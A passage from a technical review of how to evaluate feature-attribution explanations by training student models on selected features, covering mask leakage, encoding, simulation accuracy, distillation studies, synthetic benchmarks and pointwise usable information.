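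During training, the positions of the visible features are unrelated to the label, so the model can't learn to infer the label from them. Its ideal prediction is the probability of the label given the visible values alone. *Don't be fooled* (2023), which examines label leakage in explanation methods, describes the approach as computationally efficient because a single model can evaluate every method and every number of features. Jethani and colleagues use the same principle in their explanation method, REAL-X, which they compared with jointly trained methods on synthetic data, handwritten digits and chest X-rays. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) says that REAL-X adds noise to the masks so that the predictor does not overfit to the selector.

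In the three-column example, an ideal evaluator of this kind gives each label a probability of one half, because it sees only a random digit. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and the log loss is 1 bit.

The example with S, P and Q shows why an evaluation should record log loss as well as accuracy. Given only P, the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.75 to the label that matches P. The selector shows P only when it matches the true label, so accuracy is still 100%. But the log loss is 0.42 bits, and it would fall to zero if the explanation also included S.

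Even the log loss can rank a method higher for signaling information through its choice of features. A method that always keeps P, whatever the value of S, signals nothing through its choice and has a log loss of 0.81 bits. The selector that signals S through its choice has a lower log loss, 0.42 bits.

The evaluator also has to predict well from every possible subset of features, which is difficult in practice. A table with 20 columns has more than a million subsets, and there are about 17 trillion ways to keep ten cells of an image divided into 100. An explanation might select a compact patch over an object, but a random draw will almost never produce one, so the evaluator may never have trained on anything like it. If so, part of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove comes back.

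### When does an explanation encode the answer?

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both of the small examples. Let $v$ be a set of features, $X_v$ their values, and $E_v$ a variable that equals 1 when the method selects exactly that set. The explanation is encoding if, for some set $v$ that the method selects and values that can occur,

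$$Y \not\perp E_v \mid X_v$$

which means that the label and the selection are still dependent once the values are known. In other words, a person who knows the values of these features could predict the label better by also learning that the method chose them.

The definition distinguishes between cases that look the same under the information split. The table applies it to the two examples with columns and to the image with an object on one side, assuming the object is easy to recognise and equally likely to be on either side. All quantities are in bits.

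| Example | Features kept | $I(Y; M)$ | $I(Y; X_M \mid M)$ | Log loss, random-subset evaluator | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | B or C | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Object on the left or right | The object's pixels | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Control flow | P or Q, never S | 0 | 1 | 0.42 | Yes |

The mask gives away the label in the first two rows. But anyone who sees the object's pixels already knows which side the object is on, so learning that the method selected them adds nothing. In the coin-flip example, the digits contain no information about the label, and all of it comes from the selection. A large $I(Y; M)$ is therefore a reason to investigate an explanation method, but not enough reason to reject it.

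Puli and colleagues prove that existing scores can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. They propose a score, STRIPE-X, that penalises the dependence in the definition of encoding. The evaluator has to estimate this dependence from a finite dataset, which is hard when nearly every image has its own mask, so few examples share a set of features. They also applied STRIPE-X to a large language model's explanations of its own sentiment judgments, and found that the explanations encoded the answer even though the prompt asked for ones that did not.

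### Giving the student explanations only during training

Pruthi and colleagues take a different approach. Their student receives explanations while it learns and has to do without them at test time. It always gets the full input, and its target is the teacher's prediction. Its score is the simulation accuracy,

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

where $f_S$ is the student and $f_T$ the teacher. The evaluator trains one student with explanations and another without, and the explanations' value is the difference between the two accuracies. A code for the teacher's answer is of little use, because the student already has that answer for every training example and gets no code for the test examples.

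This gain measures how much explanations help a student learn to imitate the teacher, which differs from retained performance. The coin-flip explanations have perfect retained performance but should produce no gain. Even a flawless explanation produces no gain if the student has enough examples to learn the teacher's behaviour without it.

Pruthi and colleagues use two ways of learning from the marked words. Attention regularisation adds a penalty when the student's attention weights differ from a distribution spread evenly over those words. Multitask learning has the student predict which words the explanation marks as well as the teacher's answer, with the loss

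$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the teacher's answer and $e_i$ the record of marked words. The two tasks share most of the network, so practice at locating the words may improve the prediction.

They first checked the approach with passages that people had marked in film reviews. With 600 training reviews, attention regularisation raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Performance fell as they randomly removed more of the marks, with a correlation of −0.72. This supports the measure, although deleting marks is a simple way to make an explanation worse.

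### Which explanations helped the student?

The teacher in the main comparison was BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to classify IMDB reviews, which it did with 93.5% accuracy. Each explanation method marked a tenth of the words. LIME fits a simple linear model to the teacher's outputs on altered copies of the text. DeepLIFT measures contributions relative to a reference input, and layer conductance attributes importance through the teacher's first layer.

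The table gives simulation accuracy in percent for three student designs. Two are BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions, and one of these has no attention mechanism. The number of training reviews is in brackets.

| Explanation | BERT, attention regularisation (2,000) | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation (2,000) | BiLSTM without attention, multitask (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
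| None | 92.6 | 82.1 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 82.2 | 75.8 |
| Trivial code | 88.3 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 83.7 | 77.1 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4 | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Gradient × input | 92.2 | 83.8 | 77.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4 | 83.5 | 74.8 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 85.5 | 79.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.6 | 85.5 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 84.6 | 78.1 |

Attention gave the BERT student its largest gain, 2.6 points. It also helped the BiLSTM without an attention mechanism, and ranked close to the top for that student over both sizes of training set. This suggests that attention does not help only because attention regularisation trains the student on the same kind of quantity as the explanation.

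Pruthi and colleagues report that the trivial code did not outperform training without explanations, and they take this as confirmation that the measure resists gaming. The first two columns strongly support this, since the code made both students worse. In the last column, however, the code raised accuracy by 6.3 points and random words by 4.7. They do not mark the code's gain as statistically significant, and it shrank to 0.6 points with 8,000 reviews. Still, the gain suggests that the extra task can help a weak student even when the marked words explain nothing. For that student, random words are a fairer baseline than no explanation, and attention gained 2.3 points over random words, compared with 7 over no explanation.

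Different students broadly agreed about which methods were best. Pruthi and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Over all combinations of students and learning strategies, $\tau$ averaged 0.52, meaning that two rankings agreed on about three pairs in four on average. Among BiLSTMs that differed only in settings such as size and learning rate, $\tau$ averaged 0.95. An evaluator therefore needs students of different designs, because using several versions of one design will make the ranking look more certain than it is.

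The ranking also differs from the rankings produced by tests that hide words from the teacher. LIME came first on two such tests, Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness, but was among the least useful methods for teaching. Pruthi and colleagues attribute LIME's success on those tests to its training on altered sentences, which resemble the tests' inputs.

Hiding explanations at test time leaves another loophole open. During training, an explanation could consist of all the teacher's weights, and a student with the same architecture could copy them and imitate the teacher perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues guard against this by allowing only formats that people can understand, such as marked words, and by using students with different architectures.

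The size of the gain also depends on how much the student can learn without help. In a question-answering experiment, explanations from the same teacher raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and 2.9 points with 4,000, but gave no benefit with 16,000. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the training set.

### Do explanations that help machines help people?

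Pruthi and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 30 crowdworkers. Each worker saw 40 film reviews with explanations of the teacher's predictions, then guessed its predictions for 20 new reviews without explanations. Half of the reviews were ones the teacher had misclassified, so that workers could not succeed just by judging the sentiment. Workers averaged 69% accuracy after seeing attention explanations, 68% after LIME explanations and 75% after random words.

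Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, criticise the automated test because its results differ so much from those of this human study. The criticism is partly justified, since attention was clearly better than random words for most of the machine students but no better for people. However, none of the differences between the groups of workers was statistically significant, and the study was too small to show that people rank the explanation methods differently from the automated test.

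Chen and colleagues prefer to train a model on exactly the information that a person would receive, including the explanation at test time. In one experiment, their model predicted a classifier's output from a row of a table. After 100 training examples, it was 100% accurate with LIME explanations and 85.7% accurate without them. People in an earlier study were also more accurate with LIME explanations (81.9%) than without them (70.7%). Giving the model explanations at test time follows human use more closely, but it allows leakage again. LIME's linear model approximates the classifier's output near a given row, so a student model that receives its coefficients may be able to derive the output directly from them.

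In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared the two designs on explanations in ordinary language. Their teachers were language models that answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some explanations were feature attributions turned into sentences, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence in the passage. Others were rationales the model wrote, either after its answer or before it as step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

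In one test, a separate language model, the judge, read the explanation of one answer and predicted the teacher's answer to another question about the same passage. In the other test, a smaller student model was trained on the teacher's answers, with or without the teacher's explanations, then answered new questions without explanations. The table shows the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the teacher's answer.

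| Explanation | Llama 3, judge | Llama 3, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rationale after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

Naming the most important sentence helped the judge a lot but did not help the student. Hong and Roth explain that the judge can use an explanation immediately, while the student has to learn something from it that applies to new questions.

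Another, simpler reason may be that the judge doesn't see the passage. Its prompts contain the two questions and the teacher's first answer, so an explanation that quotes a sentence gives the judge text it would otherwise lack. For Llama 3, even a randomly chosen sentence improved the judge's predictions by 4.5 points. The student reads the whole passage at test time, so it already has that text.

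The gains from chains of thought are also hard to attribute to knowledge of a particular teacher. Hong and Roth asked the judge to predict one model's answers from another model's reasoning. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the task. A student trained on such reasoning may become better at answering questions in general, and so agree more often with any teacher that usually answers correctly.

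## Does a high score show that the explanation is true to the teacher?

Using the same list of features for every row rules out mask leakage, so a student that does well must get its information from the values of those features. The teacher may still have used different features.

### Three small cases

In each of these examples, the label is a fair coin flip and the explanation names a single column.

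The first example is a simpler version of the duplicate income columns. Features A and B are both exact copies of the label. The teacher outputs A and ignores B, but the explanation names B. A student given only B is always right.

Suppose columns A and B are independent coin flips, and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. The teacher has learned this rule and needs both columns for every prediction. If the explanation selects only A, a student given only that column is right half the time, no better than a student given noise.

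Suppose column C matches the label 90% of the time and column N is an unrelated coin flip. A badly trained teacher outputs N. An explanation that correctly names N gives the student 50% accuracy on the label, while one that wrongly names C gives it 90%.

| Teacher uses | Explanation names | Faithful? | Accuracy on true labels | Agreement with the teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a copy of the label | B, the other copy | No | 100% | 100% |
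| A and B together | A | Partly | 50% | 50% |
| N, noise | N | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| N, noise | C, informative | No | 90% | 50% |

The word "partly" reflects a distinction that Dembinsky and colleagues draw within fidelity between correctness, which is whether an explanation truthfully represents the model's logic, and completeness, which is how much of that logic it captures. They treat these as one criterion because the two are hard to evaluate separately. Naming A alone is correct but incomplete, and we cannot use the student's score to tell this apart from naming a column of noise.

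The evaluator's choice of $k$ may be at fault. When the teacher outputs 1, exact Shapley values give A and B equal credit, 0.25 each, so keeping only one column breaks the tie arbitrarily. With $k = 2$, the student would be right every time.

### Training the student on the teacher's outputs

The last column of the table shows the effect of having the student predict the teacher's outputs instead of the true labels. This change fully fixes the example with the noise column. The correct explanation's score rises from 50% to 100%, and the wrong one's score falls from 90% to 50%.

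A teacher that is only partly random is more plausible in practice than one that outputs pure noise. Suppose the teacher follows C except in a random tenth of the rows, where column N equals 1 and the teacher outputs the opposite of C. With true labels as the target, a student given C reaches 90%, and adding N doesn't help. With the teacher's outputs as the target, the student reaches 90% with C alone and 100% with both columns. The evaluator therefore has to use the teacher's outputs as the target to credit an explanation for revealing this flaw.

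When the label depends on whether A and B differ, the new target makes no difference. The teacher's output equals the label in every row, so the student needs the missing column either way.

A high score does not show that the explanation is true to the teacher when two columns, A and B, always hold the same values. A teacher that outputs A and ignores B gives the same output for every row as a teacher that outputs B and ignores A. A student trained on B therefore gets the same score for both teachers, even though an explanation that selects B is true only to the second. More data or a better student would not help, because no score that depends only on the selected values and the teacher's outputs can distinguish the two teachers.

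If columns A and B are always equal, predicting more of the teacher's internal state would not help show which one the teacher uses, because anything it computes from A can also be computed from B. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a test of this kind for explanations based on high-level concepts, in which a second model tries to reconstruct the teacher's internal activations from the explanation.

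The evaluator can tell the teachers apart by setting A to 0, leaving B at 1 and running each teacher on the result. No such row exists in the data, so this test brings back the distribution shift that retraining was meant to avoid. Retraining uses only inputs like those in the data, where A and B always match, so it can't show which copy the teacher uses.

Imperfect copies are easier to separate. Suppose A and B each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the teacher outputs A. On true labels, students given either column reach 90%. On the teacher's outputs, a student given A reaches 100% and one given B reaches

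$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

because A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong.

When the teacher is accurate, however, scoring the same student predictions against the teacher's outputs instead of the labels can change the score only slightly. The two scores can differ only on rows that the teacher gets wrong, so if the teacher is 95% accurate, they are within 5 points of each other. It therefore helps to report separately how often the student repeats the teacher's errors, as in the calculation from Treviso and Martins' film reviews.

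Training the student on the teacher's probabilities can reveal more than training it on the teacher's decisions. If a column moves the estimated chance of repayment from 0.9 to 0.7, the decision stays the same, so using that column helps the student predict the teacher's probabilities but not its decisions.

### The case for the score as evidence

There is a reasonable argument for classifying this test under "Fidelity", as the DFKI review does. Many explanation methods receive the teacher and the inputs but never the labels. If such a method repeatedly selects predictive features, it must be getting them from the teacher or from structure visible in the inputs. A control that ignores the teacher, such as an edge filter, helps rule out the second possibility.

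A method is unlikely to find all the informative columns by luck. If 5 of 20 columns are informative, a random choice of five has a 1 in 15,504 chance of containing all of them. A method that finds all five for several teachers is almost certainly choosing them systematically.

The argument is strongest when each informative column carries information available nowhere else in the data, because a teacher that predicts as well as possible must then use all of them. In that case, a high score for a short list is good evidence that the teacher uses the columns on it. The argument weakens as the columns overlap more or as the teacher falls further short of the best possible performance.

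Testing more teachers does not remove this limitation. Suppose an evaluator trains 100 teachers on the data with duplicate columns, and half use A and half use B. A method that always selects A gets a perfect score for all 100 but is wrong about 50 of them. A more useful check is to train some teachers without access to A and see whether the explanations change.

Consistency across teachers can be a warning sign. Dembinsky and colleagues review tests that score an explanation method higher when it gives similar results on different models trained on the same data. They consider such evidence limited, because models can learn different, equally valid reasons for a prediction.

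The main objection to the score is that the student is a new model and may use the selected features differently from the teacher. The bank's model might consider existing debt only when it exceeds 50,000 euros, while the student learns that risk rises steadily with debt. The student might also use income to estimate a hidden postcode. In either case, the student could perform well without using the features as the teacher does. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves warn that retraining can change a model in uncontrolled ways that obscure the evaluation.

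### Do students use the features their teachers use?

Researchers can check this objection using ordinary distillation, where they train a student to match a teacher's outputs and then test what it learned. *Good Teachers Explain* reports such an experiment on Waterbirds-100, a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. In the training images, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water, so a model can classify the birds by the background alone.

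The teacher was a ResNet-50 that had received extra training to make it use the bird and ignore the background. The student, a smaller ResNet-18, saw whole images and learned to match the teacher's output probabilities. A second version of the student also learned to match the teacher's explanations, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\big[1 - \text{sim}\big(E(T, x, \hat{y}_T),\, E(S, x, \hat{y}_T)\big)\big]$$

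Here $L_{\text{KD}}$ is the usual distillation loss, $E$ gives the explanation of the teacher $T$ or the student $S$ for the class $\hat{y}_T$ that the teacher predicts, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap of the regions that influence a prediction. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between the two heatmaps, treated as vectors.

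The table shows the percentage of test images on which student and teacher agreed. "Swapped" images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. Mixup means training on blends of two images.

| Training | Usual background, outputs only | Usual background, with explanations | Swapped, outputs only | Swapped, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 epochs | 95.5 | 97.6 | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| 700 epochs with mixup | 96.7 | 98.2 | 62.6 | 74.6 |
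| Five times as long, with mixup | 97.5 | 98.8 | 69.2 | 80.2 |

After 700 epochs of training only on outputs, the student closely matched its teacher on images with the usual backgrounds, but disagreed with it on more than a third of the images with swapped backgrounds. It classified only 31.1% of the swapped images correctly, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it relied heavily on the background.

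The teacher probably used the background too. Another student, a ConvNeXt, was right on 20.5% of the swapped images and disagreed with the teacher on 44.5%. The teacher could be right only on images where the student was right or the two disagreed, so it was right on at most 65% of the swapped images. Some of the students' reliance on the background may therefore have come from the teacher.

Longer training narrowed the gap, which the paper treats as further evidence that matching outputs might be enough with sufficient training. But after the longest training, the student trained only on outputs still disagreed with the teacher on 30.8% of the swapped images.

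These students received whole images, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about students trained on selected features. But the bird and the background are a realistic version of the duplicate columns. An explanation that marked only the background would probably score well on ordinary test images, whether the student trained on true labels or the teacher's outputs. Swapped images could reveal the mistake, because a student trained on backgrounds would disagree with the teacher whenever the teacher used the bird. But the evaluator would need to know which correlation to break and have images that break it.

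A second experiment in *Good Teachers Explain* started with two teachers that were almost equally good at recognising objects in photographs, with F1 scores of 72.5 and 72.8. Their explanations differed sharply because their training had optimised different properties. The overlap between the highlighted area and a box around the object was 21.3% for one teacher and 49.7% for the other. Students trained only on the teachers' outputs had overlaps of 31.6% and 35.7%, so most of the difference disappeared. Students trained to match the explanations as well had overlaps of 24.8% and 45.7%. The students trained only on outputs were much less accurate than their teachers, with F1 scores of 60.1 and 62.7, so they had not matched the teachers' predictions either.

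*Transferring Visual Explanations* (Czufarow and Babin, 2026) distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 on ImageNet with five combinations of temperature and weight on the teacher's outputs. It then measured how much of each student's heatmap fell on the object in the image, using outlines from another dataset. It used both Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which adds pixel-level detail.

Two of the students matched the accuracy of an undistilled ResNet-34 to within 0.1%, but their heatmap scores were 4.7% to 15.9% lower. The student with the greatest weight on the teacher's outputs did worst, losing 2.3% in accuracy and 26.8% on one heatmap score. With a low weight, accuracy rose by 1.0% and some heatmap scores improved, but for all five students, a smaller share of the Guided Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the object than for the undistilled network.

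The results show that models with similar accuracy can have different heatmaps. They don't show whether the students used the teacher's features, because Czufarow and Babin compared the students' heatmaps with object outlines and with an undistilled student's heatmaps, but not with the teacher's. If the teacher used the surroundings of objects, a student that copied it would get a lower score.

They also tried teachers and students of different designs. ResNet-34 students had similar heatmap scores with each of three teachers, which suggests that the student's design influenced the scores more than the teacher did. These results need caution because, for at least one of the 12 pairings, the paper gives an anticipated range of scores instead of a measured result.

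### Tests with known answers

Researchers can assess faithfulness more directly by using a problem whose answer they already know. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 sources that compare explanations with an answer supplied by the dataset. In 69 of them, the answer comes from people, for instance as an outline around an object, so the comparison tests whether explanations match human expectations. The other 50 use synthetic data, in which the researcher controls how the features determine the label.

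*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou and colleagues, 2022) is one of the 50. The review lists it among the studies that specify the responsible features explicitly and those that score a method by adding up the attribution it gives to features known to be important. This scoring doesn't use a student, so an explanation can't raise its score by naming a feature that predicts the teacher's output but that the teacher doesn't use.

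However, a planted answer describes the data rather than the teacher. If two columns are identical, a perfectly accurate teacher may use the one the researcher didn't have in mind. Dembinsky and colleagues note that synthetic datasets can have more than one valid explanation.

Using a teacher whose logic researchers can read avoids this problem. The review found 12 sources that do this, with teachers such as linear models, decision trees and small neural networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. If a researcher builds a teacher that outputs the value of feature A, an explanation that names feature B is wrong, however well B predicts the label.

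Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, drew features from known probability distributions, which let them calculate exact Shapley values for a trained teacher. For several explanation methods, they compared the remove-and-retrain score, where higher is better, with how closely the method's attributions correlated with those exact values.

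The table shows results for a neural network on invented data and for a decision tree on simulated data about wine quality. SHAP approximates Shapley values on the assumption that features are independent, and SHAPR is a version for dependent features. MAPLE combines local and global explanation techniques, and breakDown repeatedly picks the feature with the greatest effect on the output.

| Method | Match with Shapley values, invented data | Removal score, invented data | Match with Shapley values, wine | Removal score, wine |
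|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.465 | 0.945 | 0.549 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.455 | 0.825 | 0.780 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.432 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.432 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.380 | 0.004 | 0.698 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.365 | −0.108 | 0.664 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.329 | −0.064 | 0.625 |

On the invented data, the two measures rank the methods almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. On the wine data, the correlation is only 0.11. SHAPR comes closest to the exact Shapley values but has the lowest removal score, well below that of random attributions. Most of the disagreement comes from this method, since the correlation rises to 0.77 without it. The correlation is also 0.77 on a simulated forest-fire dataset, where Liu and colleagues did not test SHAPR.

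A retraining score can therefore agree well with the known answer on one problem but rank the method closest to the known answer last on another. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining may be inaccurate when features are highly correlated, although this doesn't fully explain why SHAPR did so badly on the wine data. Their retraining metric removes the selected features instead of keeping them, so the results are only indirect evidence about the student test.

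The exact Shapley values are not a perfect standard of faithfulness either, because there are two ways to calculate them, which differ in how they fill in a missing feature. The "observational" version fills it in based on its relationship to the known features, while the "interventional" version treats it as independent of them.

For the teacher that outputs A and ignores its copy B, the output is 0.5 above its average when both columns equal 1. Observational Shapley values split the credit equally, 0.25 each, because knowing either column is enough to predict the output. Interventional values give 0.5 to A and 0 to B.

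Liu and colleagues recommend the interventional version when an explanation needs to be "true to the model", such as when explaining why a model denied a loan, and the observational version when it needs to be "true to the data". Their main definition is observational, so a method can score higher by giving credit to features the teacher never uses.

Their data also provide a simple way to calculate how forgiving the student test would be. Suppose two features have a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The teacher outputs $X_1$, but the explanation names $X_2$. Given $X_2$, the remaining uncertainty about the teacher's output is

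$$\text{Var}(X_1 \mid X_2) = 1 - \rho^2$$

so the best possible student explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the teacher's outputs. The correct explanation would give a share of 1. The wrong one gives 0.25 when $\rho = 0.5$, 0.81 when $\rho = 0.9$, and 0.98 when $\rho = 0.99$. Even with the teacher's outputs as the target, a nearly duplicate feature costs the explanation almost nothing.

Explanation methods may also make more mistakes when features are highly correlated. Liu and colleagues scored how well attributions matched the effect of changing one feature at a time, and the scores generally fell as correlation increased. LIME's score fell by up to about 90% when $\rho$ reached 0.99. The metric may account for some of this decline, because it replaces each changed feature with values predicted from the others. When those predictions are almost exact, changing any feature has little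 effect on the output, which leaves little to compare with the attributions.

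## What does the score say about the explanation of one instance?

Suppose a bank turns down a loan applicant and shows her which columns its model relied on. The bank adds that a student model trained on the columns chosen by the same explanation method reaches 95% accuracy. That figure is an average over a test set, and the student's weights depend on every explanation in the training set. The applicant was in neither set, so the figure would be the same even if the method had returned nonsense for her alone.

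### In-situ and ex-situ metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues sort their 41 groups of metrics into five levels by how much they interfere with the model or the data. Level I metrics compare the explanation with the raw input, Level II metrics also use the model's outputs or internal activations, and Level III metrics alter the input. The reviewers call these three levels in-situ ("in place") because the metrics apply to the explanation and prediction at hand. Level IV metrics alter the model, for instance by retraining it, and Level V metrics require special data or a special model, such as a dataset with a planted answer. These two levels are ex-situ ("off site").

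Ex-situ metrics are useful for comparing explanation methods, but the reviewers think only in-situ metrics measure an explanation's quality in the setting where people use it. The student test is at Level IV, while hiding features from the unchanged teacher is at Level III.

According to the same review, most metrics can be adapted between local and global use. An evaluator can measure the change in a model's output for one instance instead of its accuracy over a dataset, or average many local scores into a global one. The student makes a separate prediction for every test instance, which seems to allow a local score too, but each prediction also depends on how the method explained all the other instances.

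The coin-flip example of mask leakage shows that an explanation's local score can change even when the row, the teacher and the explanation stay the same. In one row, the label is 1 and the explanation wrongly names only B, a random digit that happens to be 7. If the method's choice between B and C encodes the teacher's prediction, the student gives the correct label a probability of 1, which is a perfect score. If the method chooses between them at random, the student gives it a probability of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

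Hase and colleagues similarly point out that remove-and-retrain can only process large sets of explanations together. The local version of the student test produces a number for each instance, but the test still evaluates the whole set.

### Equal averages that hide different explanations

Suppose a test set has 1,000 instances, half with each label. Method A selects a decisive feature for 900 of them and an irrelevant feature for the other 100. The student is right on all 900 and guesses about 50 of the rest correctly, so its expected accuracy is 95%. Method B selects features that give the student a 95% chance of being right on each instance. The two methods have the same expected score, but for about 50 of the 950 correct predictions under method A, the explanation is an irrelevant feature.

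Log loss does separate the methods if the student's probabilities are accurate. With method A, the student is certain on 900 instances and gives each label 0.5 on the other 100, for an average loss of 0.10 bits. With method B, the student always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95, for an average loss of 0.29 bits. Method A therefore scores better, even though 100 of its explanations are useless.

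As with the bankruptcy column, a short global list can omit a column that only a few applicants need without lowering the score much. Suppose a column about legal disputes is decisive for 20 of 1,000 applicants and unnecessary for the rest. Omitting it loses at most 20 correct predictions, or two percentage points. If the student guesses on those 20, the expected loss is about one point. The standard deviation between training runs in Cai and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiment was also about one point, so an evaluator could easily miss the loss.

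Dropping the column can even improve the score if the list has room for only five columns and another column in its place would correct 30 predictions among the other 980 applicants. The list then omits the column that the 20 applicants' predictions depended on.

### Pointwise usable information

The closest thing to a student score for one instance is pointwise usable information (PVI). *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced it to measure how difficult each example in a dataset is for a given family of models. The average PVI over the data distribution is the usable information that the family can extract.

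The calculation needs two models from the same family. The model $g'$ trains on inputs and labels, while $g$ trains on the labels with an empty input, so it learns only how common each label is. For a held-out input $x$ with label $y$,

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y) = \log_2 \frac{g'[x](y)}{g[\varnothing](y)}$$

To score an explanation, the evaluator replaces $x$ with the reduced input, so $g'$ is the student. If the two labels are equally common, $g$ gives each a probability of 0.5. If the student gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the score is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. If it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.2, the score is $\log_2(0.2/0.5) = -1.32$ bits, and the student would have predicted better without the selected features.

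Unlike accuracy, PVI distinguishes lucky guesses from other correct predictions. With method A, 900 instances score 1 bit and the other 100 score 0, including the 50 or so that the student guesses correctly.

Method B's scores are harder to interpret. A correct prediction scores $\log_2(0.95/0.5) = 0.93$ bits and a wrong one $\log_2(0.05/0.5) = -3.32$ bits. Two instances with the same selected features and values can receive these different scores because one has an unusual label. In that case, the lower score is not evidence of a worse explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, had been mislabelled.

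They also measured how stable the scores are. On SNLI, scores for the same instances had a correlation above 0.80 between different models and above 0.85 between training runs of one model. On CoLA, where the inputs contain less usable information, the correlation between models was only 0.40 to 0.65. A student that receives a few selected features usually has less information than a model with the full input, so its scores for single instances may be less stable too.

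The same explanation could also get a different score if the evaluator stopped training at a different epoch. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI for ten epochs, the estimated usable information was lowest at the end, although test accuracy had fallen only slightly. The models had begun assigning lower probability to correct answers long before they started giving wrong ones.

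### What the pointwise score inherits from the student test

PVI depends on the choice of student, just as its average does, and it counts mask leakage as information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* reports an experiment in which L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, chose a single pixel from each handwritten digit. The predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy because the pixel's position conveyed the selector's answer. With ten equally common digits, a student that is certain and correct scores the maximum of $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, so most of these one-pixel explanations could score close to that.

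An evaluator can reduce this problem by replacing the student with a model trained on random subsets of features, which Jethani and colleagues call EVAL-X. Its score for an instance depends on the feature values it receives, not on how the method explained other instances. In the row where B is 7, it gives a score of 0 no matter which method named B.

The table compares the two kinds of model on three small examples, assuming that each model is as good as possible. All scores are in bits.

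| Example | Column named | PVI, student | PVI, random-subset model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher outputs A, and the choice of B or C is a code | B, a random digit | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher uses S to choose between P and Q | P, when S is 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Teacher outputs A, and B is an exact copy | B | 1 | 1 |

In the control-flow example, the student learns the value of S from the explanation's selection of P. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* calls this feature leakage, meaning that a selection conveys the values of features it leaves out. The random-subset model's score doesn't count this leaked information, so it is lower. Neither model detects the mistake in the last row, where the explanation names the copy that the teacher doesn't use.

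Another approach is to measure what the selected values add to the mask. *REV* (2022), a metric for explanations written in ordinary language, applies this kind of comparison to text. It objects that accuracy shows only whether a rationale is predictive of a label, and measures how much new information the rationale provides instead. For a selection of features, an evaluator could train one student on the masks alone and another on the masks with the selected values, then calculate

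$$\log_2 \frac{q(y \mid m, x_m)}{q(y \mid m)}$$

where $m$ is the mask and $x_m$ the selected values. The coin-flip code scores 0 on this measure, as it should, but so does the correct explanation that marks an object on the left or right of an image.

The choice of target can reverse the sign of the score. Suppose the bank's model wrongly predicts that an applicant will default, and the explanation correctly names the columns that led to the mistake. A student given those columns may make the same mistake. If the student gives repayment a probability of 0.2, the correct explanation scores −1.32 bits against the true label. Against the teacher's prediction of default, it scores $\log_2(0.8/0.5) = 0.68$ bits.

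### Checking the explanation on the unchanged teacher

A more direct check is to hide features of the one input and run the original teacher again. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, does this with two measures. Sufficiency is the teacher's loss of confidence when it receives only the selected words, and Comprehensiveness is its loss of confidence when those words are hidden. Low Sufficiency and high Comprehensiveness are evidence for the explanation.

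For explanations that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They note that this resembles remove-and-retrain, except that they reuse the existing model.

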